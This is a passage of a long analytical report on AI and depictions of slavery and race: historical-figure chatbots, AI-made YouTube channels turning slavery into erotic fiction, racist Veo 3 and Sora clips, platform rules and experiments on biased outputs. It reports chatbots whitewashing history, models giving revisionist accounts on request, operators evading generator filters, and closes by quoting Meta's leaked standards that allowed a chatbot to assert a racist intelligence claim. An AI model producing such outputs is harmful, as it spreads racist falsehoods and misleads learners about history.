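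Some chatbots answer in the first person as someone from the past. Historical Figures, an app released in January 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate famous people. Futurism reported that its Andrew Jackson, an American president who at one point owned almost 100 slaves, presented himself as a champion of racial equality. Its Heinrich Himmler expressed regret for his crimes, according to a Washington Post article republished by Bunk. These characters, like Gemini's images of racially mixed Founding Fathers, made the past look better than it was.

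The best-known case involving slavery is a simulation of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and guided others to freedom. The educational charity Khan Academy offered it as part of Khanmigo, an AI tutor. KTVZ reported that more than 8,000 teachers and students would test Khanmigo in the coming school year. The Washington Post published an interview with the simulated Tubman in July 2023. According to 21Ninety, the reporter, Gillian Brockell, was relieved that the simulation spoke modern conversational English. But it added little to what most Americans learn about Tubman at school, and it failed some of the newspaper's accuracy tests.

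Critics objected to more than the errors. The journalist CiCi Adams called the interview unethical and said that such uses of AI often exploit and caricature Black people. Keenan (2023), in *The Washington Post Published An Interview With AI Harriet Tubman*, quotes another critic who pointed out that newspapers could print the speeches and interviews Tubman gave in her lifetime. *Black Enterprise's Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* argues that the dead cannot consent to the use of their names and likenesses.

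Tubman's recorded speeches are an imperfect alternative, since she could not write and other people took down her words. But a historian can investigate who wrote them down, when and for what purpose, whereas a sentence made up by a chatbot has no such history.

Khanmigo reminded users that they were talking to a simulation, but *Common Sense Media's Khanmigo*, an independent review, called the answers "speculations at best" and warned that they could shape what young people believe about the figures it simulated. Pupils know Khan Academy for reliable lessons, so they may not think to check the answers.

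Later studies suggest that simulated people tend towards caricature. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan had language models describe 197 historical events from the viewpoints of people directly and indirectly affected. The directly affected characters were consistently more exaggerated. A simulated enslaved person would be directly affected by slavery, so the same exaggeration is likely, though the study covers history in general.

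Stereotypes also appear when models imitate ordinary present-day Black speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examines samples of simulated interviews, in which the speakers often came from single-parent homes in rough areas and escaped through basketball or the army. Some interviews also expressed pride in Black history and language. This is more positive, but it still makes the speaker represent a group, as in the stories about Black women that Bonil and colleagues collected.

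Alexander Hamilton's case is different because plenty of evidence survives. *The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026) argues that models reproduce popular versions of historical people, such as the hero of the musical *Hamilton*, instead of reasoning from documents of the time. According to AI Engineer (2026), a simulated Hamilton presented himself as a consistent opponent of slavery. The real Hamilton belonged to an anti-slavery society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for relatives and clients. The simpler Hamilton could score highly on a personality test because he is coherent and recognisable.

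Fixed rules can prevent some of these errors. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a simulated Theodore Roosevelt built for his presidential library. Its hidden instructions list modern words to avoid, set rules for contested history and require factual honesty. The system also looks up material while it talks. This approach suits Roosevelt, who left a huge number of letters, books and speeches, but there would be almost nothing to look up for a woman known only from a bill of sale.

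Access to documents does not guarantee accuracy either. *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge* (2026), a pilot study using Polish textbook questions, found that an answer could appear well grounded and still depend on one false historical fact.

### Restoring a voice or inventing one

Hartman's case for invention, as Sui and colleagues present it, starts from the fact that slave owners kept the records. If historians accept only what documents prove, slave owners will have detailed biographies and the people they owned will remain entries in a ledger. That standard depends on what slave owners chose to write down, so it is less neutral than it seems. A story that stays close to the evidence can at least show readers that an enslaved person had a life beyond the ledger entry.

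Another argument appeals to empathy. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) discusses how films and museums can make past suffering feel personal, and suggests that conversations with chatbots might do the same. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) proposes that museums steer chatbots away from facts and towards personal, emotional stories, and tell visitors that the stories contain fiction. In one student design for the National Museum of Denmark, a Viking sorceress tells visitors' fortunes.

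This works for a sorceress because she is invented and nobody expects her predictions to be true. It is a poor model for a real enslaved person, because the records most often lack private feelings, and models were worst at guessing thoughts and opinions in the test by Sui and colleagues. Emotional involvement also does not necessarily help people learn. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people watched history videos with an AI-generated narrator. When the narrator had the viewer's own face and voice, viewers felt more absorbed but did worse on the quiz.

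There are two separate objections to inventing a voice for a historical person, one about accuracy and one about authority. Bard's account of John Cox shows that a fluent story can erase the details that made a life unusual, which is the opposite of what Hartman wanted. A reader who learns from it that Cox swam the Potomac understands him less well than one who learns only his name. The objection about authority is that a company that simulates Tubman's speech decides what she would say, and neither she nor her descendants get to object.

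Users can also manipulate simulated people. *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026) found that every model it tested gave far more revisionist accounts of history when users asked for them. A user could ask a simulated enslaved man to say that he was happy with his master, reviving the stereotype of the contented slave. The risk may be greater for obscure subjects. Ulloa and colleagues tested five models on questions based on denialist claims about four mass atrocities. The answers were generally accurate about the Holocaust but less reliable about the Cambodian genocide, which has far less coverage.

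Critical fabulation is easier to defend in an essay than in a chatbot. An essayist can write "perhaps", show the document and stop where the evidence runs out. A chatbot character who says "I remember" presents a guess as a memory, and a warning at the top of the screen does not show the user which sentences are guesses. Chatbots also tend by design to answer every question, whereas Hartman's method sometimes requires leaving a question unanswered.

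The two sides want different safeguards. Sui and colleagues call for suggestions that stay within the evidence, several alternatives instead of one definitive story, a record of each suggestion's sources, and a human scholar to make the final judgement. Thomas wants tests that check simulated people against documents from a specific moment in their lives. These measures would limit invention without banning it, and rule out commercial videos that use slavery as a setting for erotic entertainment.

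Critics give priority to the original sources. In *EdSurge's Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024), Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education, says he wants pupils to read primary sources without a filter. AI can also help readers find information in these sources. Entity recognition, the technique behind *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, marks the people and places named in scanned documents, so a reader can find enslaved people missing from the archive's index. The software can miss or misread a name, but the reader can check its results against the page.

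Some critics also want the communities concerned to control the material. According to an NZCity article on how the video generator Sora shows colonial rule in New Zealand, developers could train models on archives curated by Māori, but only if they respect Indigenous authority over the data and images. Community control would partly address the objection about consent, although descendants may disagree and many enslaved people have no known descendants.

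A museum could combine the two sets of safeguards. For a woman known only from a bill of sale, it could display the document, explain who wrote it, and offer two or three possible accounts of her life, each marked as conjecture and linked to records of women in similar circumstances. Visitors could ask a chatbot about those records, and it would answer as a guide rather than as the woman herself.

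## Videos that turn slavery into erotic entertainment

Some YouTube channels make up erotic stories about enslaved people and present them as documented history. In August 2026, BBC News Brasil reported finding at least 150 channels that published such stories with the help of AI. Together they had about 80 million views and more than a million subscribers.

Most of the plots present the relationship between an enslaved person and an owner as a love affair or a sexual adventure. *IA transforma escravidão em fantasia sexual para gerar cliques e dinheiro* (Blanes, 2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, describes videos that romanticise violence as well as these relationships. The channels advertise each story with an AI-made cover image. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm*, an entry in a public list of AI incidents, adds that the videos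 look highly realistic, exist in several languages and earn money. The BBC's reporting is better evidence, because an AI system wrote the OECD entry, which does not represent the organisation's official view.

The number of channels is a minimum, because reporters can count only the channels they find. Someone who watches ten videos adds ten views, so the number of views is higher than the number of viewers. The channels average about 530,000 views and 6,700 subscribers each, but a few successful channels may account for most of both.

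Stable Diffusion sexualised women when the prompt described them only by nationality, whereas in these videos the sexual content is deliberate because the channels are selling it.

### How the channels make money

A channel of this kind needs scripts, a narrator, pictures and covers, and AI can supply all of them at little cost. Futurism describes a similar YouTube channel, True Crime Case Files, which invented murders and often gave them highly sexual plots. ChatGPT wrote about half of each script, the channel's owner wrote the rest, and an image generator made the pictures. The owner said he included odd details and outlandish names as hints that the cases were false, but many of the channel's millions of viewers seem to have believed them. One viewer commented confidently on the sexual relationship between a man and the stepson he killed, the subjects of one of the videos, who had supposedly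 had a secret affair.

The income comes mainly from advertising. A channel can apply for a share once it has 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year, and YouTube then pays it 55 per cent of the advertising revenue from its long videos. If advertisers paid two dollars per thousand views, the 80 million views would bring in 160,000 dollars, and the channels would receive 88,000 of that, or just under 600 dollars each. The real rate could be much higher or lower, and some of the views probably carried no advertisements. But the example shows why an operator would want to run several channels and publish often, since a single channel earns little and another video costs almost nothing to make.

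In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, says that AI lets people make more good videos but also enables "content farming", the production of many nearly identical ones. Platforms also encourage high output. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, quote TikTok's advice to creators to keep sharing fresh material that "doesn't require a big production budget".

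Shocking subjects help cheaply made videos spread. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* covers an extreme case. In another article, about Instagram, 404 Media explains that people who are horrified by a clip tend to stay on it, comment or send it to a friend. The recommendation software counts all of this as interest and shows the clip to more people. An erotic cover about slavery could attract attention in the same way, including from people who click because it offends them.

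Such operators in Brazil also use subjects other than slavery. iG's *Como avatares de IA alimentam um mercado lucrativo no Brasil* (2026) reports that invented people, from fake doctors to romantic profiles, attract millions of followers there and make money for their creators. Terra's *Canais no YouTube promovem novo jeito de desinformar* (2026) describes channels that put real politicians into AI-made fiction, supposedly as entertainment.

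### Coercion told as romance

The historians and other experts in the BBC's report objected above all that the videos present coercion as romance. Slavery was legal in Brazil until 1888, and an enslaved woman was her owner's property. If she refused him, he could have her whipped or sell her away from her children. She may have had feelings for him, but she could not safely say no or leave. A story that omits this portrays rape as courtship and revives the stereotypes of the sexually available woman and the contented slave.

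Some owners and enslaved women had lasting relationships. João Fernandes de Oliveira, who held the contract for Brazil's diamond mines, bought Chica da Silva in 1753, freed her soon afterwards and had 13 children with her. Their relationship is well documented, but an honest account of it has to include the purchase. The problem with the videos is therefore how they treat power, and a story about an owner and an enslaved woman can avoid this problem.

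The experts' other main objection was that the channels present invented stories as documented fact. Viewers cannot look up a person who never existed, and they may take a made-up affair as typical of slavery. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes the same practice in the United States, where accounts promise a lost story about slavery or the years after it and then make one up. Greene does not say how many of these accounts there are, and he sells a history newsletter that competes with them, so his article is better evidence that the practice exists than of its scale.

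A channel could answer one objection but not the other. Labeling a story as fiction would remove the false claim to be history but leave the romance unchanged, and a truthful account of an owner's abuse could still carry an erotic cover.

### What YouTube's rules cover

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* bans videos that glorify violence against people because of their race or sex, use stereotypes to promote hatred, or minimise a well-documented major violent event. Each ban could apply to the slavery videos, but none fits them easily. A love story may contain no slurs or calls for violence. The policy does not mention slavery, and its examples of minimising, such as claiming that the victims were actors, concern single events. A reviewer could reasonably decide that a romance minimises slavery by leaving out the coercion, but would need to follow the story and know the history.

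The rules on sexual content are easier both to apply and to evade. YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* bar advertising from videos with highly sexualised themes, titles or cover images, including computer-generated ones. Videos with romance, kissing and "sexual tension between characters" can earn money if the scenes are not explicit. Because this test depends on what the video shows, an operator can make a video look more suitable for advertisers by describing an assault as a love affair and leaving out the sex.

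YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated scenes that never took place. They do not have to disclose using AI to write a script or to make a title or cover image. A channel could therefore use an AI-written story and an AI-made cover without a label, as long as the video itself contained no realistic AI pictures.

According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, labels for realistic AI content now appear below long videos instead of inside the description. Since May 2026, YouTube has also added labels automatically when its software detects substantial realistic AI content that a creator has not declared. A label does not affect a video's recommendations or income. It shows only how the pictures were made, so viewers cannot use it to judge whether a story is true, since true and invented stories can both have AI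 pictures.

YouTube's monetization rules come closest to describing these channels. They exclude templated storylines and videos in which characters repeatedly face the same situation with the same outcome. They also exclude misleading narratives, such as realistic pictures that convince viewers a celebrity has died. Under a separate rule, YouTube denies income to AI-made "experts" who give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. History is not among the listed subjects, so it is unclear whether the rule covers AI-made historians.

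YouTube published this wording in July 2026, a few weeks before the BBC's report. A spokesperson said in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) that the rules had not changed. If so, channels that repeated one plot about an owner and an enslaved woman were never entitled to advertising income, and those that earned it had got past the company's checks.

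### How many channels disappeared

When the BBC's reporters later counted again, about 10 per cent of the 150 channels, or roughly 15, had gone. The count does not show how many of the others had stayed online but lost their advertising income, or whether YouTube removed all of the missing channels or some owners closed their own.

YouTube also has penalties short of removal. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, channels that repeatedly come close to breaking the hate speech rules lose their advertising income, and YouTube recommends borderline videos less often. These penalties would suit stories that romanticise slavery without openly promoting hatred. Outsiders cannot easily check whether YouTube has used them, because it does not announce either change on a channel's page.

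Fake doctors have drawn a stronger response in Brazil. Google removed 46 channels that used AI to invent doctors after the federal attorney general's office sent it a notice, Monteiro de Barros reported in October (*Google remove 46 canais do YouTube que usavam IA para criar*, 2026). In December a São Paulo judge ordered the company to close 14 more such channels (LatinAmerican Post, *Brazil Sends Google the Bill for YouTube’s Fake AI Doctors*, 2026). Some viewers had said they stopped taking their medication after watching the videos.

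The numbers differ partly because the harms differ. A court can act on evidence that a patient stopped taking a medicine, while the damage from a false picture of slavery is spread over many viewers and harder to prove. Outside pressure also seems to matter. YouTube removed the channel of videos showing women being shot only after 404 Media asked about it. But such cases may exaggerate the role of journalists, because channels that YouTube finds and removes itself rarely make the news.

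### Racist clips made with Veo 3 and Sora

A year before the BBC's report, other AI videos had made entertainment out of racism and historical suffering. *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* (Richards, 2025) described clips that Media Matters, a progressive media-monitoring group, had found on TikTok. Most seemed to come from Veo 3, a Google video generator that had been available for only six weeks. Richards identified them by Veo labels, hashtags, user names and visible faults such as garbled text.

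Many of the clips showed Black people as monkeys or criminals, or made jokes about the police killing them. The most popular of these jokes had 14.2 million views. Other clips mocked Asians, Jews and immigrants. Some re-enacted atrocities. In one, which had a million views, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp presented his day as a cheerful video diary. Another showed a rider in Ku Klux Klan robes chasing a Black man.

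The camp diary and the slavery romances both leave out the victims' terror, the diary to make a joke and the romances to tell a love story. Nobody is likely to mistake the diary for a real recording, but the people who run the slavery channels want viewers to believe their stories. Richards argues that hateful pictures can reinforce racist beliefs without looking real, and points to the long American history of racist cartoons.

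The article is a collection of examples, so it does not show how common such clips were on TikTok or among videos made with Veo 3. Its view counts are also hard to compare with the BBC's, because TikTok counts a view almost as soon as a clip starts.

Several captions presented the clips as the AI's own opinion, for instance by saying the user had asked it for an "average" flight on a cheap airline. Some commenters joked that even AI was tired of Black people. Yet a user had chosen the subject and probably asked for the monkeys, or at least decided to publish them. Attributing the clips to the AI makes an old insult look like a neutral finding and hides the person who made it.

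OpenAI faced a similar problem with Sora, its video generator. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. that, according to Greene, showed him shoplifting and wrestling Malcolm X. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* reports that OpenAI responded by blocking users from reproducing King's likeness. The company announced this as a pause in October 2025, after King's estate complained.

A block of this kind works for a famous man with recognisable features and heirs who can object, but it cannot protect the enslaved people in the Brazilian videos, who are invented or unnamed and have no estate to object for them. Blocking every picture of an enslaved person would stop the videos, but it would also prevent teachers from using such pictures in lessons.

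### Digital blackface

Axios calls such videos a form of digital blackface, in which people who are not Black create Black or brown characters online to get attention or spread disinformation. The name comes from 19th-century minstrel shows. Greene traces the practice to Thomas D. Rice, a white performer who became famous in the 1830s for a shuffling character called Jim Crow.

During the US government shutdown of November 2025, Sora users made videos of Black women boasting about selling their food benefits. Fox News reported on the videos as if the women were real and later issued a correction. Axios found that one person who shared a clip knew it was fake but still encouraged others to pass it on because it supported that person's view of benefit fraud.

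Some operators copy real people instead of inventing characters. In June, *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Mimic Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reported that the two platforms were taking steps to remove AI personas that appeared to use Black women's content without their consent. Women whose content is used this way can complain, as King's estate did.

The definition of digital blackface refers to the creator's race, and many operators are anonymous, so it is often unclear whether the slavery videos qualify. The objections to the stories apply regardless of the operator's race, because presenting rape as romance misleads viewers just as much when the operator is Black.

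### The generator, the user and the platform

The people who order the videos bear most of the responsibility for the subject, because they choose slavery, ask for a love story and decide to call it true.

A generator can still make the result worse by adding details that nobody requested. If an operator asks for "an enslaved woman in a plantation house", the model may make her young, smiling and half-dressed. Researchers cannot tell from finished videos how often this happens because the prompts are secret. They could find out by giving that prompt to several generators and comparing the pictures with those for a free woman in the same house.

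Generators can also refuse requests. Axios notes that OpenAI banned slurs and graphic violence on Sora, and that Google's policy for Veo prohibits hatred. Such rules work best against requests that are offensive in themselves. But an operator can request a harmless picture of a landowner and a servant looking at each other on a veranda, then add the slavery and the sex in the narration. A filter that checks one picture at a time would not detect the problem, and an operator whose request is refused can switch to an open model.

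The platform's payments probably explain much of why there are so many of these videos. An operator who wants only income has no reason to keep using slavery as a theme once it stops earning money. But money doesn't fully explain these videos. People still made single eight-second clips with Veo 3, even though TikTok's main payment scheme covers only videos longer than a minute. Some may have wanted followers they could profit from later, and others presumably enjoyed the joke.

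YouTube has the best means of reducing the supply of videos from the Brazilian channels. It has access to the title, cover, narration and the channel's other videos together, which no generator has, and it decides who gets paid. Its reviewers do not need to watch everything, because YouTube tells them to concentrate on a channel's main theme, most viewed videos, titles and covers, where a channel devoted to erotic stories about slavery is easiest to recognise. A few reporters found 150 such channels, even though users upload more than 20 million videos a day according to Tubefilter, a scale that YouTube cites in its defence.

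If a channel makes its videos with Veo, Google supplies the generator, hosts the videos and takes a share of the advertising revenue. It could then compare what users asked for with what they published, although doing so routinely would mean monitoring the work of many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Serious fiction under the same rules

Stricter rules could also affect serious works that share the videos' basic subject. The film *12 Years a Slave* (2013), based on Solomon Northup's memoir, shows an owner raping an enslaved woman. *A Escrava Isaura*, an antislavery Brazilian novel from 1875, is about an owner who pursues an enslaved woman against her will.

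YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Its reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, and then whether it has enough context to stay online. Brief nudity within a longer story is more likely to qualify than a collection of nude clips. For hate speech, the context has to be in the pictures or sound, so a disclaimer in the description is not enough. A drama that makes a slave owner's violence plain should meet this requirement, since the condemnation is part of the story.

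Explicit scenes could cause more difficulty. YouTube says it may remove "violent physical sexual assaults" even when a video provides context, and does not say whether this includes acted scenes. A film that shows a rape as a rape could therefore face a greater risk of removal than a video that disguises one as a kiss. The advertising rules similarly favour scenes without visible violence or sex. A filmmaker can keep the assault off screen and still make clear what happened, but rules that encourage milder images do not make the stories more truthful.

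YouTube's ban on repetition should not affect a serious series, because the same characters can return as long as each episode has its own storyline. YouTube also accepts AI as a tool for telling an original story. The rules can stop channels from mass-producing one plot or passing it off as history. But they would still allow a single original, well-made story, such as *Gone with the Wind*, that glorified a slave owner and portrayed coercion as romance, provided that it was not presented as true.

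## What viewers and readers take from biased outputs

Critics of the slavery romances fear that viewers will believe them, and critics of skewed portraits and stories have a similar worry. Audits cannot show whether this happens, so some researchers have shown different outputs to randomly assigned groups and compared the groups' answers. Several of these experiments found that biased outputs changed people's judgements, but most measured the change only within a single session.

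### Pictures of financial managers

In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 100 people looked at 100 sets of six real faces. Each set had a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), all of similar age and attractiveness. For each set, participants clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager.

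Half of the participants then saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of whom were white men. The images appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times, for a total of two and a half minutes. The other half saw abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then repeated the first task.

The share of clicks on white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent in the group that saw the managers and fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent in the fractal group. The difference between these changes is about seven percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 13, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. A drop in clicks on Asian women accounted for about half of the increase for white men. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

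The clicks are an indirect measure of belief. Someone who thinks 30 per cent of financial managers are white men, and that every other group is smaller, could reasonably click on the white man every time. Participants also knew the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. They did the last task straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

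### What Google's pictures can show about generated ones

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment for *Online images amplify gender bias*, in which they asked 423 Americans to look up 22 occupations each. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, and another searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

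Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either of the other groups, or 3 per cent of the length of the scale. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

The study compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones, and none of its conditions used a generator, so it can't show how much a generator's own skew adds to the effect. But one of its explanations does apply to generated pictures, because they usually have to show a gender, which a text can leave out. Pictures also had more influence when both formats specified a gender. The average strength was 0.41 for people who had uploaded such a picture and 0.35 for those who had uploaded such a text.

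Guilbeault and colleagues also tested participants three days later with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words, in this case men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the image group still showed a significantly stronger association than the control group. The researchers call their implicit results merely suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and its scores varied between their own studies.

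### Balanced and counter-stereotypical outputs

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four experiments to test whether uniform sets of pictures strengthen stereotypes and varied sets weaken them. Participants saw six generated faces and then estimated a percentage, such as how many American journalists are white or how many Middle Eastern men have beards. In all four experiments, people who saw a varied set gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures. Uniform sets raised the estimates in every experiment except the one about the share of white people in an occupation.

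Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference. Labeling pictures as AI-generated may therefore do little to reduce their influence.

AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as less biased, but these questions have factual answers. About three quarters of American journalists are white. In the varied set, one journalist in six was white, which is further from the true share than six out of six. The experiment is good evidence that people generalise from pictures they have just seen, but not that varied pictures make them better informed.

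Text can also push judgements towards stereotypes or away from them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose the character traits that seemed to fit strangers' faces. They judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 new ones with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each person based on traits the researchers had chosen.

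Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotypical. Advice that gave men typically female traits and women typically male ones reversed the original bias, but participants followed it less readily. It was more persuasive when GPT-3.5 elaborated on the traits than when the system only recommended them. Every face in the second round came with advice, so the experiments show that people follow biased suggestions but don't show whether those suggestions change how people later judge strangers without advice.

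The same limit applies to *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), in which 123 university students each wrote a career plan for an invented graduate. The graduate's biography was the same for every student except for the name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral chatbot, and some with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to favour gender-typical careers. A classifier measured how many sentences were "agentic", meaning they described ambition, independence or achievement.

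| Help with writing | Plans that suggested a gender-typical job | Agentic share for men minus share for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 0.117 |
| Neutral chatbot | 39.0% | 0.032 |
| Biased chatbot | 71.4% | 0.242 |

The biased chatbot widened the gap by reducing agentic language about women, while plans for men hardly changed. The students may have copied suggestions without believing them, but a real graduate given such a plan would still get the biased advice. The hidden instructions made this chatbot much more biased than the neutral version, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

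According to Hossain and colleagues, Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found that gender bias did not transfer from an AI writing assistant to students' peer reviews in German, probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias. Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that stories people wrote with an AI system stayed stereotypical even when it suggested words that went against the stereotype.

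### Harm without a change in belief

Generated faces can also affect real people without teaching anyone a stereotype. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Eight profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Another 12 applicants, all with real photographs, were the same for everyone.

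Participants who saw the generated faces put 72.5 per cent of those 12 applicants forward for an interview, compared with 77.4 per cent among those who saw ordinary photographs. They also found the applicants less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight, so the experiment can't show whether participants reacted to the faces being artificial or to their being very attractive.

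The generated faces had an average attractiveness rating of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. In the researchers' own audit, the average gaps for different generators ranged from 0.34 to 2.06 points, all smaller than the 2.76-point gap here, so typical generated faces would probably have a weaker effect.

*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports the result closest to "no effect". Participants saw mock search results from a photo app that had made mistakes, such as wrongly finding an oven in a picture of a woman. Mistakes that fitted a stereotype barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but participants, especially women, experienced them as more harmful than neutral mistakes. Men tended to object more when the software wrongly found cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women.

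These findings are compatible with those on financial managers, because three hundred views of generated managers look like evidence about who does the job, while a mislabelled oven is plainly an error and gives no information about how many women cook. Experiments that test only beliefs would not detect the distress that Wang, Bai and colleagues measured.

### Stereotype threat

Stories may particularly affect readers from the group they portray. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues argue in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) that stories in which Maria needs help from John could expose Latina pupils to stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group or of being judged by it. According to the theory, this fear uses up mental capacity and can lower performance on a difficult task.

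*Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* describes the 1995 experiment by Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson that made the idea of stereotype threat famous. Black participants did worse than white participants on a verbal test only after being reminded of stereotypes about race and intelligence. A later meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies found that women under stereotype threat scored 0.22 standard deviations lower in mathematics.

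More rigorous tests have not supported the effect on women's mathematics. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) combines eight repetitions of a 2005 experiment that had found a drop of 0.82 standard deviations with 45 participants. Among the 822 women in the repetitions, the drop was 0.006, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. For this experiment, that interval rules out both the original result and an effect as large as the meta-analysis average. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the report, calls it the most rigorous test of this effect so far.

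Vassel and colleagues also rely on a 1999 study in which Asian American women did better in mathematics when reminded of their ethnicity and worse when reminded of their gender. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* found neither effect. Alston, Darity and colleagues also did not find that stereotype threat lowered scores at a historically Black university, whether a Black woman or a white man ran the session.

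The psychologist Mary Murphy, a former student of Steele's, defends the theory of stereotype threat in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She distinguishes feeling threatened from scoring lower, which she says happens only when a test is very difficult and the stakes are high. She also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect has faded for women in mathematics but persists for race, and reports that a large new study of Black students is under way. A critic commented under the article that the 1995 definition concerned the risk of actually confirming a stereotype, so a theory about feelings alone is a different theory.

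Neither account gives much reason to expect a 100-word story about Maria to lower a pupil's marks. Reading it is not a high-stakes test, so it does not meet Murphy's conditions unless an exam follows. Some pupils might more plausibly feel belittled or out of place, as the reactions to the photo app suggest. Vassel and colleagues did not test readers, but researchers could give pupils either the original stories or versions with the names swapped, then ask how much they felt they belonged in the subject.

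### From one session to years of use

Laboratory experiments may overstate how much biased pictures influence people. Participants see many similar examples in a row, then answer a question on the same subject before they have had time to forget them. In daily life, people also see photographs, read news reports and meet real colleagues, which may correct a false impression.

But a session may also miss effects that build up. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated the share of dots moving right, then saw an algorithm's answers, which were about 25 percentage points too high. Their own later estimates rose by an average of five points over five blocks, and the error grew by about one point per block. In a related test, participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although both influenced them equally. Kidd and Birhane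 (2023) had already warned that beliefs people form with high certainty can become hard to revise.

A simple model shows why the duration of an effect matters so much. Suppose each day's pictures shift a person's estimate by s points, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades before the next day. The shift stops growing once the daily loss equals the daily gain, at

long-run shift = s / f

If s is one point and 90 per cent fades overnight, the shift never exceeds about 1.1 points. If only 10 per cent fades, it approaches 10 points. An experiment that ends after one session would give the same result in both cases. Real beliefs are more complicated, but researchers can't estimate the long-run effect without measuring how fast the shift fades.

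A year-long randomised trial could measure how biased pictures affect the people who see them. Researchers could work with schools and offices that already use a picture generator for presentations. Some would keep the usual output, others would get pictures that match labour statistics, and the rest would get equal shares of men and women. The software would record which pictures people saw. A separate survey would ask participants to estimate who does various jobs and to choose between job applicants, and would ask pupils which careers they were considering. Participants would take it before the trial, after a month, after a year, and six months after all groups had returned to the same pictures.

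Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16 / d² people per group. The effect in the financial manager experiment was 0.46, which requires about 76 people per group. An effect of 0.1 would require 1,600 per group, or 4,800 across three groups. Because classmates and colleagues see each other's slides, the researchers would have to assign whole schools and offices to a group, which would raise the number further.

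Participants would still see skewed pictures elsewhere, so the trial would measure the effect of changing one generator, not of removing the skew from all media. A similar trial could test stories, using a writing assistant that varies which characters give help and which need it.

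## Criteria for deciding whether an output is harmful

Developers have to decide what their models may produce before any year-long trial could show how people react. They write rules, which the people who train the models apply. The most detailed rules are usually confidential, but one set from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became public on 14 August 2025 in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

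### Meta's internal standards

The reporter, Horwitz, had seen a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable from Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

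Meta's standards banned hate speech and dehumanising people, but they let a chatbot demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race. To show the difference between demeaning and dehumanising, the document gave two sample answers to a request to argue that Black people are "dumber than white people", both printed in Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids*. The acceptable answer asserts the claim outright, cites average IQ scores and ends with "That's a fact." The unacceptable answer has the same text plus one sentence calling Black people "brainless monkeys".

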